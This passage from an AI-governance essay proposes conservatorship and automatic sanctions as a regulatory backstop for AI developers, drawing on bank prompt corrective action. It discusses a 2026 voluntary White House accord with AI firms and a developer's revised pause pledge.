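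Putting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship kept the mortgage market working while penalizing their owners and managers. As its last step, a backstop could use something similar, with the supervisor appointing a conservator to run the developer, maintain service for customers and stop the dangerous work. The threat of conservatorship would be more credible than the threat of expelling a large developer, because it would do less harm to the public. Congress would have to create the power, and the government would need people able to run an AI company at short notice. It would also need a plan for ending the conservatorship, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in theirs more than 15 years later.

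### A government that favours the industry

Mandatory steps limit a supervisor's discretion, but Congress can change them, as it did in 1994 when it dropped the 1991 Act's numerical standards under section 39. *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* notes that the Act still gives regulators wide discretion over how to resolve troubled banks, although it requires them to do so at the least cost.

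In 2026 the US government has preferred voluntary arrangements. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

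The accord is some evidence that this government would resist a law requiring it to punish developers on a schedule. The government does sometimes act against developers, though, and had abruptly restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three months earlier. Both events show that it wants to keep its freedom to act. A developer therefore cannot predict whether a breach will bring a shutdown or nothing, and may expect good political relations to matter more than good controls.

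Developers also have trouble binding themselves, because private firms face time inconsistency too. Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it replaced that policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge required little sacrifice when Anthropic made it, but more as its models became more capable and the race became closer.

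Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training that summer, but it set the terms of the pause itself, and a promise that only the developer enforces is weak support for a public guarantee.

A backstop could start its sanctions automatically, so that a government friendly to the developer would find them harder to drop. If a developer missed a restoration deadline, its bond would pay out and the release freeze would begin unless the supervisor published a signed order to stop them. The order could expire after 90 days, as a decision to delay closing a bank does under prompt corrective action.

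The other members of the industry pool could also have a say in any waiver, because they would pay part of the cost if the developer caused a disaster. Under PCA, the FDIC must similarly consent when another agency supervises the bank. But the pool members are the developer's competitors, so they would be less neutral than the FDIC and might want to keep its model off the market even if it was safe. A safer rule would let them demand an independent review of a waiver but not block it.
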